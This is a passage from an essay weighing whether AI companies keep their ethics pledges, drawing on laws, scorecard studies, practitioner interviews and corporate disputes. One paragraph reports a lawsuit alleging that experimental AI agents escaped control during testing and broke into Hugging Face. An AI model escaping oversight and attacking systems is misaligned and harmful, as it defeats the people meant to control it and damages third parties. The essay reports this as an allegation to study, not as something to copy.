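However, the law is much narrower than Keymolen's account. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that manipulates a lonely user or leaks a diary falls far below that threshold. The company also writes its own framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, although penalties for several violations would add up.

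In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November, in the state's most prominent case so far. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, failed to follow its own internal policies, and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

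The state still has to prove its allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute rather than SB 53, although unfair competition law can also cover conduct that breaks other statutes. A company could thus be sued over a false assurance even before California had a law about AI frameworks. Enforcement also depends on access to information. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened, and an ordinary user could not have found out.

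In the EU, the AI Act takes a similar approach to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers have had legal duties since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company writes its own safety framework, gives it to the European Commission's AI Office and has to implement it. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

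The July 2026 amendments that delayed the rules on high-risk systems also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Before the amendments, the trade site ComplexDiscovery reported that oversight of general-purpose models would start on 2 August as planned. From that date the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, a far stronger external motive than California's penalty. By early December 2026 the Commission had held this power for only four months.

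*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. Keymolen need not regret this, because fines can push a company to keep its pledges, but people decide for themselves whether to trust it. To decide, they would need a way to find out which pledges it has kept.

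## What scorecards, interviews and tested pledges show

Researchers have checked whether companies keep their pledges by reading their public documents and interviewing the people who build AI. A few disputes have also shown what companies do when a pledge becomes expensive to keep. None of this evidence was designed to test Keymolen's account, which she says still lacks an empirical test. She only conjectures that few technology companies fully meet it. Applying the evidence to her three pillars therefore takes some interpretation.

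### Public documents

Keymolen supports her doubts about voluntary ethics with a count published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. Of more than 160 AI ethics guidelines, only ten had proper enforcement mechanisms. Haas and Gießler (2020) reported the count in *In the realm of paper tigers*. They wrote that most of the guidelines were vague, and asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none.

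The figure is only partly about companies, because governments and civil society groups wrote roughly two thirds of the guidelines. It is also old. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists 167 documents, but the organisation last updated it in April 2020, before ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act, and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024.

A company may also follow a guideline that nobody enforces. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this by comparing what 16 companies promised with what they did. Seven of the companies made eight pledges to the Biden administration in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models by simulating attacks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up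 a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, and tell the public what their systems can and cannot do.

Wang and colleagues broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company scored 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the other ten companies.

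Small gaps between companies' scores mean little, because the paper's figures don't always agree. Microsoft's score, for example, is 83 per cent in the text and 73 per cent in a table. The average for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in another table. That difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analytics company, which passes all three indicators by default in the table because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Both averages are poor, since ten other companies scored zero. Default passes also raised the average for marking AI-generated content to 92 per cent, because companies whose models produce no images or audio passed automatically.

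Some of the indicators come close to what Keymolen asks of a company:

| What the company had published | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The capabilities of its main model or system | 16 |
| Uses that it prohibits or does not intend | 15 |
| Uses that it intends | 12 |
| Limitations specific to its model or system | 12 |
| Evaluations of severe safety risks | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |
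| Evidence that its trust and safety team has resources or authority | 2 |

Every company described its capabilities, which also helps to sell the product. Keymolen's first pillar also requires a company to state the limits of its competence, and the scorers judged that Apple, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI had not done this adequately. OpenAI failed here despite having the highest total score. Its system card for the o1 model discussed several safety problems, but Wang and colleagues did not find a comprehensive description of the model's limitations. The twelve companies that passed had generally put the information in model cards and technical reports, whereas Keymolen wants it in the product itself.

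The last row of the table is relevant to commitment because staff who see a problem can do little about it without resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Anthropic did not pass, although it otherwise scored well.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its pledge. The company may still have kept it. For example, it could have given a safety team the power to stop a launch without announcing it. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and they may have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

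A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform also prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave the point anyway because they credited any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against the pledge. Encryption also protects privacy, which the companies had promised to advance, so the two pledges conflict here, and a yes-or-no score cannot show that.

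Companies that document their work well score better under this method. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but those sources are the most likely to reveal a broken pledge. It is also unclear whether the pledges changed anything, since a company that tested its models after signing might have done so anyway. Partly to answer this question, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each pledge, for instance after six months.

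The scores are therefore better evidence about companies' assurances than about their competence or commitment. They support Keymolen's complaint that companies say more about what their products can do than about how those products might fail, but they can't show how many companies deserve trust.

### Interviews with practitioners

Interviews are more useful than system cards for learning what happens when an engineer raises a problem two weeks before a launch, because system cards don't include this. Keymolen relies on *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) when she writes that AI practitioners feel constrained by companies and governments. For that paper, Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from business, the public sector and universities.

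All of them considered ethics an important part of their work, but they thought many others shared the responsibility for it. In their view, legislators, employers and clients set the goals, practitioners built systems to meet them, and users and the systems themselves then produced unplanned effects. One practitioner in the public sector said that the first question was whether something was legal, and that ethics was "nice to think about". Another, at a company, called the employer highly ethical but could not recall its motto, saying "I can't remember what all the acronyms stand for".

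This fits Keymolen's argument that competent employees are not enough if the company sets the wrong goals. One practitioner described data scientists who are told to maximise profit or clicks without any moral framework. But the interviews also show that practitioners have more freedom than this suggests. Clients often did not understand the technology, so practitioners made many trade-offs without consulting them, sometimes because time was short. A practitioner who blames the client, the user and the machine may overlook these decisions, and techno-moral competence would have to include noticing them.

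Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied the people technology companies hire to put ethics into practice. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. They had approached more than 150, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns.

Most product teams were friendly to the ethics workers, but the ethics workers lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money and were reluctant to delay a launch. They often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were hardest to make. Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefits of an ethical change were hard to measure. One intern had to look for evidence that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing down engagement,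 and never saw any that was strong enough. Ethics workers also lost contacts they depended on because companies reorganised so often. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

They got results mainly by persuasion. One avoided words like "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help the team make a better product. This could work well with an interested team, but an indifferent one could ignore the advice. Raising a problem was also personally risky. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups bore more of this pressure.

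Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because these workers did sometimes change products. Their findings suggest a company whose staff have techno-moral competence but whose leaders are not committed enough. Keymolen's demand that ethics be part of the organisation and the business model addresses this problem. More concretely, the interviewees wanted leaders to require reviews early in development, set aside resources for them, and let ethics workers insist on changes before a launch.

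The sample is clearly biased, since ethics workers may notice obstacles that managers would describe as ordinary business. Ali and colleagues did interview a director with no ethics role at a large technology company. He said he had never needed its fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. One interview cannot settle who was right, but it suggests that some managers may not see the problems ethics workers are trying to fix.

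Conditions have improved since the earliest studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and some discovered bias only by chance. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised roles and regular procedures. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation, which may ease the difficulty with metrics that Ali and colleagues described. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought AI ethics had become a more important issue.

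The review also supports Keymolen's view that much of a company's motivation comes from the law. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and many traced this to the GDPR. But legal pressure did not guarantee good work. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, some companies formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. Across the studies, practitioners lacked training, and their organisations supported them unevenly.

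Deng and colleagues draw mostly on what practitioners said about their own work. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people as they work, and only two included controlled experiments. Nine had participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them access to the industry but also a stake in its reputation. The improvement may be partly real and partly the result of practitioners learning how people talk about responsible AI.

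### Pledges under pressure

Keymolen regards conflicts of interest as the real test of a company. A few of these conflicts have become public, and the companies did not all respond the same way.

Google's pledge began with a staff protest. As Orr and Davis recount, 3,000 employees signed an open letter in April 2018 against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project came to a halt. That June, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a company blog post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The revised principles still promised human oversight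 and respect for international law and human rights.

Google changed its pledge openly and gave a reason that its executives may sincerely believe. But the change also let it compete for contracts that the old list would have excluded, so we can't infer its motive from the stated reason. The removal shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge once circumstances change, which is the weakness Keymolen sees in ethics programmes that nobody outside the company enforces. It does not prove that Google went on to build a weapon.

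The case also shows a gap in Keymolen's account. She asks whether a company serves the people who count on it, and she mostly has users in mind. The people a weapon or surveillance system targets are not Google's customers and may never have heard of its principles. They need the pledge more than most users do, but it is hard to describe them as people who trust Google.

Anthropic kept a similar pledge despite serious consequences. In early 2026 it wanted assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.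 The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

A company that cared only about its income from the government would probably have given in. Anthropic may also have expected the refusal to improve its standing with other customers or its own staff, so the refusal is good evidence of commitment but not proof. The Pentagon, also a customer, saw the matter very differently. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026 that the court's majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A company would struggle to enforce limits on how others use its models without some continuing control, but that control also gives a customer reason to doubt that the product will do what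 the customer needs. Keymolen does not say in her account whom a company should serve when the people who rely on it want incompatible things.

In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened a different pledge. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it had promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The new version no longer required it to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

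Kaplan's explanation may be right, since a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful developers building the most advanced models. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A law that bound all developers would remove that disadvantage, so outsiders could learn something about Anthropic's motives from whether it supports such a law when legislators propose one.
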